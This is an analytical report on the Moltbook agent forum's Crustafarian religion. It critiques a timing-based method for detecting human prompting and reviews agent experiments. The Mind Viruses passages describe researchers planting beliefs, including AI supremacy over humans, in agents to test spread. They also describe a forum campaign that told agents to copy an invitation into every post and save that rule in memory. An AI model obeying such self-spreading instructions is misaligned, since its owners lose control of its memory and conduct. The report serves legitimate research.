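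Li then traced six themes that had attracted press attention. For each theme, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post or comment containing one, and looked up its author's timing class. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown that followed the discovery of Moltbook's open database. The operators reset every agent's key during the shutdown, and Li expected content that depended on human effort to become rarer afterwards.

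| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in share after the shutdown | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular (CoV above 1.0) | 2.53-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular (CoV above 1.0) | 2.88-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular (CoV above 1.0) | 2.48-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (CoV 0.88) | 7.22-fold | Likely human-seeded |
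| "My human" | Not classified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

Crustafarianism's share fell from 0.51% to 0.18%. Its first author was the agent that announced the Church of Molt on 29 January.

In places Li states the conclusion as fact, for instance that "a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness", but Li also acknowledges that the study had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted on which to test the method. The accuracy of the 0.5 and 1.0 cut-offs is therefore unknown.

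### Agents left alone can look irregular

The method assumes that an agent posts regularly if its owner leaves it alone. But the heartbeat only determines when the agent visits Moltbook. In the routine that Zerhoudi and colleagues reconstructed, the agent may or may not post on each visit, and every visit without a post lengthens the gap between posts. If the agent posts with the same probability q on each visit, the CoV of its gaps approaches √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three out of four visits.

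The table gives the scores of some imaginary agents whose owners never send them a message:

| What the agent does | CoV | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on every four-hourly visit | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts on half of its visits, at random | 0.71 | Mixed |
| Posts on one visit in ten, at random | 0.95 | Mixed |
| Leaves ten gaps of four hours, then forty of half an hour | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
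| Leaves twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every half hour for eight hours a day | 2.58 | Human-influenced |

Real agents had reasons to behave like the last three. The change to half-hourly visits came midway through the period Li studied, so an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would have changed its rhythm. Some agents probably ran on laptops their owners closed at night. Every agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a long gap in its record.

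The shutdown could have distorted the scores badly. Li says it lasted about 44 hours and doesn't describe removing that gap from the data. If the gap stayed in, an agent that kept to an exact four-hour schedule for the whole fourteen days, apart from the shutdown, would have scored about 1.0. One that joined later or stopped earlier, but posted both before and after the shutdown, would have scored higher. Li would have classed nearly all of these agents as human-influenced, even though they kept to their schedules whenever the site was online.

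Li's figures fit this explanation. Autonomous agents made up 9.2%, 47.9% and 39.3% of those classified in three shorter periods, but 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Li found that lengthening the study from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, because agents that had looked regular over a short period no longer did. Owners intervening more could cause this, but so could a schedule change or a pause. New agents joining also affected the figures.

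Zerhoudi and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. They examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of their 40-day study. They counted a CoV of 0.7 or more as irregular, and 99 of the 100 agents met that standard. Yet these agents were plainly automated, since most had a median gap of less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. Software that works through a batch of tasks and then waits produces many tiny gaps and a few long ones, and therefore a high CoV. This isn't an exact test of Li's method, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and Li didn't, but it shows that software's timing can be very irregular without a person at the keyboard.

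### Prompted agents can look regular

An owner can also seed a religion without disturbing the schedule. If SOUL.md describes the agent as a prophet, the agent may preach on every visit and get a CoV near zero. The same can happen if the owner tells it once to publish a sermon every four hours. Li recognised that an owner could imitate the heartbeat by sending prompts at regular times, but thought this would take away much of the owner's flexibility. An owner who gives a standing instruction doesn't have to send those prompts.

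Some agents in the autonomous class may have been simple money-making scripts. One group of 156 similar posts concerned "CLAW Mint", apparently a way of creating crypto tokens, and 64% of the posts' authors counted as autonomous. A program that requests tokens at fixed intervals is highly regular, but only because someone who wanted the tokens set it up that way.

The CoV therefore measures whether something interrupted or changed an agent's posting rhythm. It can't detect a persona or a standing order, the kinds of seeding that matter most for a religion, because an agent follows these in its scheduled posts without changing their timing.

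The score also describes an agent's whole record, whereas the dispute about the Church of Molt concerns a single post. Moltbook was a day old when the church opened, so the founding agent's score must rest mostly on later posts. Its high CoV therefore does not show whether its owner, rk, ordered the church. If rk told the truth and woke to find a finished religion, he would have had every reason to start messaging his agent about it, and its later posts would have become irregular. If he instead ordered the church in the evening and then left the agent alone, the timing might have been regular.

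How much the score should change our minds depends on how often unprompted agents post irregularly. Nobody has measured the real rates, but suppose that 70% of prompted founders and 40% of unprompted ones score above 1.0, and that we start out thinking a founder is equally likely to be either. A score above 1.0 then raises the probability of prompting from 50% to 64%. If only 5% of unprompted founders scored that high, the probability would be 93%, but 5% seems far too low because irregular timing has so many other causes.

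### Four first authors

None of the six themes began with an agent in the autonomous class, and Li treats this as important evidence of human origins. But only four of the six first authors had a timing class, and 15.3% of all classified agents were autonomous. If timing had nothing to do with starting a viral theme, a group of four would include no autonomous agents about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

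The result is even less surprising given the figure for the forum's early days. From 30 January to 2 February, only 9.2% of active authors counted as autonomous, so four random agents would include no autonomous ones 68% of the time. Three of the four first authors scored above 1.0, but four random agents would include at least three with such scores 39% of the time. At the overall rate of 15.3%, Li would have needed 19 classified first authors, none of them autonomous, to bring the probability of a chance result below 5%.

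Li also biased the sample by choosing themes that had gone viral, since viral cases tend to exaggerate the human role. A fairer test would apply the same procedure to themes that nobody shared, such as gardening or chess. If their first authors posted just as irregularly, we could not infer anything specific to religion from the timing.

For some themes, the earliest post containing a keyword may have little to do with what later became famous. The keywords for consciousness, for example, included "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. This problem is smaller for Crustafarianism, whose first match was the announcement that founded the church.

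Li's rules made it easy to classify a theme as human-seeded. Unless a theme matched the platform's own suggestions, Li called it likely human-seeded if either its first author scored above 1.0 or its share fell more than twofold after the shutdown. The only other verdicts were "platform-suggested" and "mixed", so Li could not have classified any theme as likely unprompted. An earlier version of the paper classified hostility to humans as "mixed". Li changed this to "likely human-seeded" because the theme's share fell, although its first author's timing hadn't changed.

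Li also relied on the style of the founding post, whose absurd humour, exact numbers and religious phrasing had, in Li's view, "the hallmarks of human creative composition". But language models can easily write absurd scripture with numbers in it, as they did in the 2024 conversations behind Truth Terminal's gospel. A model trained on many human jokes may well write the same announcement as a human joker.

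### How the paper changed in five days

An earlier version, dated 7 February, used fewer posts and reached the same main conclusion. Some of the evidence for it changed considerably:

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts needed for a score | 3 | 5 |
| Autonomous agents | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced agents | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Timing and signs of promotion in posts | Weakly related | Unrelated |
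| Timing and the owner's X profile | Weakly related | Unrelated |
| Mean comments in threads started by autonomous agents | 24.8 | 14.7 |
| Mean comments in threads started by human-influenced agents | 21.8 | 24.3 |

The new minimum number of posts probably explains part of the rise in human-influenced agents. An agent with three posts has two gaps, and the CoV of two gaps can't exceed 1.0 if we calculate the standard deviation as in the example of Agents A and B. Under that formula, the first version could not have classed such an agent as human-influenced. Li attributes the rise to the longer study period and to leaving out comments.

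The loss of the supporting evidence is more serious. In the first version, Li argued that timing must measure something real because it correlated with other signs of human involvement. Agents with very irregular timing were more likely than very regular ones to have an owner with no followers on X (28.5% vs. 18.3%), and their posts had more signs of promotion or of an assigned task. If timing reflected only random variation, Li wrote, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles".

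Five days later, with more data, Li found no significant relationship with either. Li now called this result informative, saying it showed that the signals captured different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but by the reasoning in the first version, it is also what we would expect if timing captured nothing about human involvement. However, the later version judged content by a cruder keyword method, which may have missed a real connection.

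Owners' profiles may never have been a useful signal. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median owner had no followers and 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a biography, yet their agents performed no differently from others. Many people probably opened an X account just to verify an agent, without planning to manipulate anyone.

Comment counts matter for selection because they may show whether prompted posts draw more attention on the forum. In the later version, threads started by human-influenced agents drew about 1.7 times as many comments as those started by autonomous ones. But the first version had found a small difference in the other direction, which Li interpreted as agents preferring each other's unprompted work. Because the result reversed in five days, it is a poor basis for estimating how much selection favours prompted posts.

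Some passages seem not to have been updated since the first version. Both versions describe 158 groups of similar posts, with 9,091 posts in the largest coherent group, although the number of posts more than doubled between versions. Li says in a note that the whole study took less than three weeks, that Li relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis and checked the work, and that errors may remain.

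### Who came back first

With the other signals gone, Li relied mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. In the first six hours after Moltbook restarted, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that agents run by people returned first.

But the same version also reports a surge of autonomous agents from 3 to 6 February. Li attributes it to agents on a heartbeat resuming "before human operators re-engaged". The two figures could both be right, because one covers six hours and the other four days, but the explanations contradict each other. Li also says both that scheduled agents needed no manual work after the reset and that their owners had to notice the problem and reconnect them.

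The 36.9% used for comparison nearly matches the overall share of human-influenced agents in the first version, but the later version's overall share is 54.8%. That is still far below 87.7%, though the long gap in posting during the shutdown could account for much of the difference. Agents that posted before the shutdown and again just after it would tend to look irregular whether or not a person was prompting them. Many agents in the overall group had no such gap because they posted only before the shutdown or only after it.

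Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. According to Li's methods section, the site went offline at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours later. But Li uses a figure of 44 hours throughout, which would fit a start on 1 February, the date in the paper's introduction. Neither date explains why Li's data include 101 comments from 2 February by four of the busiest accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. If the site was online for part of that time, Li may have drawn the line between "before" and "after" in the wrong place.

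### Why Crustafarianism's share fell

Li took the fall from 0.51% to 0.18% of posts as a sign that the religion needed people to keep it going. But growth in other posts would also have lowered the share. All six themes lost share, including "my human", a theme Li attributed to the platform rather than to owners, so the cause may have been unrelated to religion.

The two versions of the paper provide a rough test, because the data in the first end on 5 February and those in the second on 10 February. Between versions, the measured fall for "my human" grew from 2.47-fold to 3.93-fold, and secret languages went from a slight rise to a 1.55-fold fall. In both cases the later share was about 1.6 times lower in the second version than in the first. Two unrelated themes are unlikely to lose their human supporters at the same rate, but a flood of posts on other subjects would have reduced both shares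 by the same factor.

Crypto tokens were probably behind much of that flood. In the week before Moltbook restricted crypto posts on 14 February, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted an average of 24,055 crypto posts a day in the "general" submolt alone, 40.5% of everything posted there. Many were short commands to create tokens, which contained none of the words Li used to find posts about cryptocurrency. Li's search probably missed these commands, but they still counted towards the total number of posts. This may be why crypto's share of posts in Li's data appeared to fall by more than half just as crypto spam was taking over the forum.

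If about 40% of the later posts were spam of this kind, Crustafarianism's share of the remaining posts would be 0.30%, still well below 0.51%. Spam would have to make up about 65% of the later posts to explain the whole fall. Other studies can't supply the spam percentage for Li's data. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* recorded more posts on 9 February alone than Li collected in fourteen days, so the two datasets must cover that day very differently. But Li has published the analysis code and derived data, so anyone could probably work out how much of the fall spam explains by removing the token commands and counting Crustafarian posts per day.

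The keywords may have exaggerated the fall as well. They included "prophet", which an agent discussing Islam might use, and "the claw". If the search matched parts of words, "the claw" would also have matched "the Clawdbot". Clawdbot was OpenClaw's original name, so people and agents had good reason to use it less after the change.

Dilution and loose keywords probably don't explain everything. The joke may have worn off, as jokes on human forums do. The reset may also have stopped sermons that agents were writing unprompted, if owners had to reconnect their agents by hand and some didn't bother.

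### One busy preacher

The reset could have had a large effect on Crustafarianism because one agent wrote most of the posts about it. The evidence comes from an appendix to *Mind Viruses*, whose researchers looked for ideas that spread from agent to agent on Moltbook. They started with about 1.4 million posts from before 19 March and removed those that mentioned a heavily spammed type of token, which left 0.7 million. A keyword search for language such as "you must share" or "modify your soul" reduced these to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged which were real attempts to make other agents pass something on, leaving about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors.

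The researchers then compared links, unusual names, shared strings of ten words and overall similarity to look for posts that resembled these attempts. Several clusters at first looked like successful contagions, but in nearly all of them, one agent or a small group had written most of the posts, and activity ended soon after they stopped posting.

The clearest example was a campaign for a submolt called askmoltys. An agent named MizukiAI asked readers to post there, copy the full invitation into every future post and save this rule in their memory. Seven accounts wrote most of the posts at matching, regular times, and the researchers thought one person was probably behind all seven. A few other agents also followed the instructions, but they stopped when the seven accounts did, and there was no sign that anyone had joined because of a convert's invitation.

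Regular timing here pointed to a human organiser, though under Li's rule the same accounts would probably have counted as autonomous. Timing was more informative because the researchers compared the accounts with each other. Li made a similar comparison of four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those collected by 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent owners or agents would be unlikely to comment so close together on 877 posts, so one operator, or several working together, probably ran all four accounts.

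*Mind Viruses* found one exception to the general pattern, Crustafarianism. Other agents contributed more to it than to the askmoltys campaign, and some of this activity continued briefly after the main preacher slowed down. The religion evidently had some appeal beyond a single account. The researchers call the other posts "organic", but they had no access to owners' prompts.

The recruiting post in the appendix appears to be early, since its title is addressed to "the 45", only slightly more than the 43 prophets rk reported on the first morning. Fewer than ten posts from other agents repeated its installation command, so the researchers concluded that the church's files either were not designed to make converts recruit others or failed to do so.

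If one agent wrote most of the posts, the fall in Crustafarianism's share may mainly reflect what happened to that agent. It might have lost its connection in the reset, reached a new posting limit, or had an owner who moved on to something else. The same percentages could result from thousands of agents losing interest in religion or from one agent posting less often.

*Mind Viruses* cites Li to support the view that people with bots drove much of the apparently spontaneous behaviour on Moltbook, but this does not independently confirm the timing method. The paper's appendix gives its own evidence that few accounts were responsible, which does not establish whether those accounts were prompted.

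### "Fundamentally ambiguous"

The Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies manipulation on social media, analysed about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and reached a more cautious conclusion before Li did. According to Li, the institute judged the attribution of posts to humans or AI "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence the content through several channels that the site's design did not block. Li criticised the institute for treating this difficulty as a conclusion rather than as a problem to solve.

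For individual posts, the institute's verdict has held up better than Li's solution. Public data can show that four accounts belong together or that one agent dominates a topic, but not what an owner wrote in SOUL.md. Still, "fundamentally" is too strong if it means nobody could ever know, because the owner knows and the agent's logs may contain the answer.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of 15 days of posts, did not check whether every account was a machine, and limits its findings to text that appears to be written by an agent. It suggests testing whether each account's style stays consistent across posts. A sudden change might show where a person had taken over. This may not work well on Moltbook, because Li found that a typical author's posts differed greatly from one another, whether or not they came at regular intervals.

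Li suggests that a better test of the timing method would be to run agents whose prompts the researchers know. They could leave some agents alone, give others a religious persona, send a third group occasional orders to preach, and measure each group's CoV. The same runs would show how often agents without religious instructions wrote about religion.

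## Experiments with and without a human seed

In an experiment, researchers write the agent's instructions themselves, so they don't have to infer them from the timing of its posts. They can also count all of the agent's output, including what nobody would bother to share. Several groups have run such experiments since 2024. The experiments differ most in how much religious material the researchers supplied at the start.

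### Twenty priests in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera about AI agents in the video game Minecraft, describes the experiment with the largest human seed. Altera ran one simulation with 500 agents, about 200 of them in six towns and the rest in the countryside. A language model made up personalities for 480 agents. The other 20 were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion from 2005 whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests all started in the same town and were given a strong desire to convert others.

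The researchers measured conversion by searching the agents' statements for keywords. They counted an agent as a direct convert if it used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups grew steadily and were still growing after two hours. The religion also reached new parts of the map as priests and converts travelled to other towns.

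The words clearly spread, but it is less clear whether agents adopted the faith. An agent that told a priest it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a direct convert. Agents could also move up the scale but never down, so the number of direct converts could not fall. In the measure's favour, Minecraft has no pasta, so agents had little reason to use these words unless they had heard them from a priest or a convert.

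People had supplied the god, the doctrine, the clergy and the zeal, so the experiment tested whether agents pass on a religion, not whether they invent one. It also had no comparison group. Twenty agents with an equally strong desire to promote a card game might have done just as well, which would suggest that the result came from persistent promotion rather than anything specific to religion.

The other 480 agents came closer to a test of invention. The researchers had a language model summarise the agents' goals and pick out recurring themes, which included ecology, dance and meditation. Pranks were popular in one town. The paper's examples include no new religion, though the researchers weren't looking for one. They write that agents trained on human knowledge cannot simulate the emergence of new social institutions, such as democracy and money, from nothing. That standard may be too strict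 for religion, since new human religions also borrow from old ones.

### Beliefs planted in one agent

The experiments in *Mind Viruses*, whose appendix traced Crustafarian posts on Moltbook, used beliefs that were not religions. The researchers planted a belief in one agent, along with a drive to spread it, and checked whether other agents adopted it. The beliefs concerned whale welfare, the moral standing of AI, the dominance of a particular country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

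In one setting, six agents shared a programming task. The researchers counted an agent as a convert only if its memory file clearly argued for the belief at the end, a much stricter test than whether it used the word "spaghetti". Some agents met this test enthusiastically. In one run, they began writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. Agents can evidently become devoted to a cause without a god, so the spread of Pastafarianism is weak evidence that they are especially attracted to religion.

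In another setting, agents met in pairs, talked briefly, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Agents with no task and no defined identity were more likely to adopt the planted belief. Those with a task often focused on it and did not pass the belief on. Agents given a short warning about self-spreading ideas almost never adopted the belief.

A newly installed OpenClaw agent with little in its SOUL.md and nothing to do resembles the more susceptible agents. But agents became more suspicious when told they had joined a social network. The researchers also built a small imitation of Moltbook, where their usual methods failed to produce a belief that kept spreading through posts. Crustafarian recruiting posts also spread poorly on the real forum.

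### Where the mystical language came from

The planted texts often sounded mystical, even when they were about something else. They spoke of resonance and echoes, and told the agent that it carried ancient memories. A language model had written them, so the researchers wanted to know whether the style was its own habit or a response to their prompt. They had the model write new texts under the original prompt and under a reworded one, which left out cues such as the file name SOUL.md and explicit mentions of memory being wiped. Another model then checked the texts for six recurring themes:

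| Theme | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% |
| Resonance, waves, echoes and mirrors | 29% | 23% |
| A coming convergence or great unity | 50% | 45% |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 86% | 85% |
| Protocols | 85% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 75% |

The consciousness and persistence theme fell by 43 percentage points, so the researchers' wording was responsible for much of it. But the category is broad, and persistence is a natural subject for any text that has to survive a loss of memory. Resonance barely changed, and with at most about 100 texts per prompt, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six points.

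These percentages describe texts that a model wrote to order, so they don't show how often agents talk like this when left alone. They show that the model associated spreading an idea with mystical language, and that this association partly remained after the rewording. The researchers found similar themes with other models, though Llama 3.3 was an exception.

OpenClaw's design includes some of the cues that the rewording removed. Regardless of their owners' views on religion, its agents have a file called SOUL.md and regularly lose their context. Because the rewording changed several words at once, we can't tell how much the word "soul" contributed. If it contributed a lot, a programmer's choice of file name may have made thousands of agents slightly more likely to write about souls.

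The researchers also looked for a pattern associated with the mystical style in the internal activity of two models, Gemma and Qwen, and compared it with the patterns for various characters a model can play. "Oracle" was among the closest characters in both models, as was "prophet" in Gemma. "Student" was among the most distant in both. A model trying to spread an idea may therefore start to write like a prophet, whatever the idea is. This could apply to the Moltbook owner who told his agent to go viral. An order to attract attention might make a sermon more likely even if it doesn't mention religion, though the experiment did not test such an order.

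Beliefs also changed as they passed from agent to agent. One chain began with a message that urged agents to take a position on AI rights and join a "covenant" in which they would bear witness to each other's existence. Several meetings later, the agents had dropped the position on rights but kept the covenant, which they hadn't invented, as a practice of treating the next mind as real.

### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

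Claude's self-conversations contained the least seeding. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk for 30 turns, with no assigned topic and opening instructions such as "You have complete freedom". It described these conversations in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on how the company had tested the model. The card's word counts cover 200 of the conversations.

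In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote spiritual or poetic passages. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, though the card gives no exact percentage. Among religious symbols, the folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5% of the transcripts and the om symbol, which is sacred in Hinduism, in 32%.

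Other writers then overstated the finding by attaching the 90–100% figure to the spiritual ending. Ko and Geiping (2026) wrote in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that "upward of 90%" of the conversations moved through philosophy and gratitude, then dissolved into symbols. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* put the share at "~100%".

Anthropic called this tendency the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points. The company said it had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way and had observed no comparable state.

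The results depended heavily on the conditions. When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual had happened. In automated safety tests, which gave the model specific tasks or roles, it reached the blissful state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. That is a smaller share than in the open-ended conversations, but in one way more impressive, because these tests had not invited the model to talk about whatever it liked. In one of them, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude ended with a short poem about a gateless gate.

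Opus 4 usually ends up in bliss when it talks to itself, but it seems to do so very rarely when it talks to people. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between people and an earlier version of the model for signs of extreme happiness, and found 1,787. Of these, 3.87% were joyful explorations of consciousness, which is about 69 conversations, or one in 3,600 of the total. This is only a rough guide, because the screen would have missed calm spiritual talk and some users may have asked for such conversations.

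Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to the distortions that build up when an AI copies an image again and again. As Ko and Geiping summarise the explanation, each copy of the model reflects back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 0.2% of what the models write at the start is spiritual, and that this share grows by a fifth with each turn. It would be only 0.7% after seven turns, which hardly anyone would notice, but almost half after 30.

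If this explanation is right, Moltbook was a poor place for the drift to develop, because agents visited briefly, most comments received no reply, and few agents had anything like a 30-turn conversation. Agents could still build up a theme by saving it to their files or reading many similar posts.

### Other models and other endings

Later experiments show that spiritual language is common in self-conversations but far from universal. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports on 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. It counts results for six of them, with five conversations each, and 21 of those 30 conversations reached spiritual bliss. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for more Claude models, based on 200 conversations of 30 turns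 for each model.

| Model | What usually happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B | Spiritual or symbolic language in the first half, which then continued | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
| Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mostly stayed in earlier phases | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness was the commonest topic (about 72%) | *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* |
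| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness was the commonest topic (about 35%) | *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity was the commonest topic (about 46%) | *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself was the commonest topic (about 50%) | *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* |

The summary's *Overview* reports that 55% of conversations between two copies of Claude Mythos Preview ended in loops about being unable to finish. These loops are also an attractor state, though they aren't a religion.

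The 35% for Opus 4 seems to contradict the 90–100% in its system card, most likely because the lower figure counts conversations mainly about consciousness, while the higher one counts any that explored it. The opening instructions also differed. Someone could quote either figure accurately, but readers would get a very different impression of the model depending on which one they saw.

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much the same in three studies. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that it mostly stayed out of the spiritual phases, and the unofficial summary describes it as talking about the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics and found that Haiku commented on the discussion and led other models to do the same. This consistency suggests that models have their own conversational habits and that bliss is one of several.

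In the same debates, copies of a single model tended to end up in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic, even when the researchers replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with neutral ones. The models did not all converge on the same ending. Two copies of an AI can therefore settle into a stable pattern without the conversation turning spiritual, at least when they are discussing a policy question.

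Some features of the newest study may have made bliss look more common. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models they were testing, assign each conversation to one of six phases. The last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", counted as bliss. The phases came from earlier work by Recursive Labs, whose preprint notice *Mapping Claude’s Spiritual Bliss Attractor* describes a progression towards spiritual language. A judge that must place every conversation somewhere on a path to bliss may report more of it than one that can also answer "none of these".

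The effective sample is also smaller than 30 conversations, because copies of one model behave alike. If each of the four models in the table's first row reached bliss all five times, they account for 20 of the 21 cases. The result is closer to four of seven models reaching bliss than to 21 independent successes.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that models reach bliss from different starting points, so it reflects the dynamics of dialogue more than any particular model or prompt. Their own experiments make this doubtful. Three of the seven models mostly didn't reach bliss, and the main conversations all used the same prompt. In it, the researchers told each copy that it was an AI talking to another AI, and invited it to explore any direction "that calls to you". The prompt isn't religious, but its wording sounds somewhat spiritual.

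More direct prompts have larger and more predictable effects. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers prompted models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to keep attending to their own processing, and the models then reliably claimed to have experiences. An instruction with no religious words can therefore steer a model towards the subject of its own consciousness, and Claude's conversations usually moved from that subject to spiritual ones.

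Asking a model single questions about its beliefs would not have revealed any of this. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire that measures, among other things, how much people see the world as alive and intentional rather than mechanical and indifferent. On average, the models scored lower than humans. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lowest, yet in a long conversation it used spiritual language and was one of the four models that settled into bliss.

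### What the experimenters still chose

These studies report how many conversations they ran, so selective sharing of screenshots cannot explain their main result. At least some models regularly produce spiritual language in some open-ended conditions without being asked for it.

People still set those conditions. Anthropic decided that two copies should talk to each other for 30 turns without a task. The fixed length may have mattered most, since copies that were free to leave usually did so before they became spiritual. An experimenter who keeps two models talking after they would have said goodbye gives religion time to appear, even without introducing any.

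Developers also influence the models by choosing the training text, which includes a great deal of religious writing, and by training them further to behave in certain ways. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B on their questionnaire. The version without the further training rated the world about as alive as people do, and the version with it scored significantly lower. The further training seems to have moved this model away from a mystical outlook, but it may do the opposite to another model in another setting.

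This report treats ordinary training as part of the model's tendency, unless someone deliberately includes material for a particular religion, as Ayrey did with Truth Terminal. This is partly a matter of convention. Experiments on language models can't show whether AI would be religious without any human influence, because the models learned everything they write from people.

Reports of the results outside the laboratory reintroduced selection bias. The best-known passage in the system card comes from a conversation full of spiral emojis. IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* quoted it, and the interviewer read part of it aloud at the start of *Claude Finds God*, a conversation with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish. But the spiral appeared in only 16.5% of the 200 transcripts. The average was 15 per transcript, or about 3,000 in total, and a single transcript contained 2,725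 of them, about nine-tenths.

The interview's title, "Claude Finds God", also overstates how religious the conversations were. Claude discussed unity and then fell silent. According to Anthropic, it almost never mentioned supernatural entities, and the spiritual themes were mostly non-religious ideas associated with Buddhism and other Eastern traditions.

### From spiritual language to a church

The Church of Molt had a name, five tenets, a scripture, prophets and a way to join, none of which appeared in Claude's self-conversations. The two copies of Claude agreed with each other about cosmic unity and wrote less and less, until in some conversations they exchanged empty space. They did not try to recruit anyone, but nobody else was there to recruit.

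Still, a model that easily writes about consciousness, memory and eternity needs little help to turn that language into a church's doctrine once it has a reason to, such as an owner's order or a forum where other agents are competing for attention. In Project Sid and *Mind Viruses*, agents were good at spreading a message that somebody had given them and told them to pass on. Together, these results make it plausible that an agent could write and promote Crustafarianism after a very short instruction.

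These experiments are weaker evidence that an agent would found a church without any instruction. To do that, an agent has to change its aim as well as its language, because it must decide that others should believe something and then organise them. In the experiments where beliefs spread, the experimenters supplied that aim, and it did not appear in the self-conversations. If rk's account is true, his agent came up with both the language and the aim on its own.

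It is also unclear which of these results apply to his agent. Claude Opus 4.5, which Scott Alexander had in mind when he discussed the church, is not among the models in the table. Of the smaller models from the same generation, Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss and Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

### A test with many Moltbooks

None of these experiments shows how often a community of agents founds a religion when nobody suggests one, or how much each kind of suggestion adds. Moltbook can't show it either, because it happened only once and thousands of owners changed things at the same time. A researcher could instead set up many small copies of the forum, identical except for one feature:

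| Version of the forum | What changes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: plain names, a personality file not called SOUL.md, no messages from owners |
| Soul | The personality file is called SOUL.md |
| Lobsters | The forum and software have names about claws and moulting |
| Persona | One agent's file describes it as a mystic |
| Vague order | One owner tells an agent to go viral |
| Religious order | One owner tells an agent to found a religion |
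| Comparison order | One owner tells an agent to found a chess club |

The comparison order would show whether religion spreads better than other things an agent might promote. Cues may also work together, so one more version should combine the lobsters, the file name and the vague order. For example, lobster names might have no effect alone but give an agent trying to go viral the idea for a church.

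The researcher should count communities rather than agents, because agents in one community read each other's posts. If 5% of baseline communities founded a religion and 30% did so under some other condition, about 40 communities of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting rarer events would take many more. Suppose that each community has 200 agents, roughly the number active on Moltbook when the Church of Molt appeared, and that one agent in 10,000 founds a religion without being asked. There would then be a 45% chance that 40 baseline communities contained no founder at all, whereas 300 communities would contain six founders on average.

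People or models that don't know which community the output came from would need to score all of it, including posts with no upvotes. The lobster names would reveal the condition, so someone should first replace every animal name with a neutral word. The scorers should record three things separately: spiritual language, a religion that has a name and a doctrine, and a religion that attracts followers whose owners didn't tell them to join. They would need to settle these definitions before reading any of the output.

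Researchers should repeat the whole test with several models, since Grok and Qwen may produce different results. They should also include both short visits, like those on Moltbook, and long conversations, where spiritual language seems more likely to appear.

Such an experiment would still not settle who thought of the Church of Molt. Suppose 2% of communities start a church without being told to by an owner, and 90% do so when told. If owners in one community in ten give that instruction, about 83% of the churches will come from communities that were told to start one. If owners in only one community in a hundred do, the figure is 31%. The experiment can estimate the 2% and 90% rates, but to find out how many owners give the instruction, someone would have to ask them and get honest answers.
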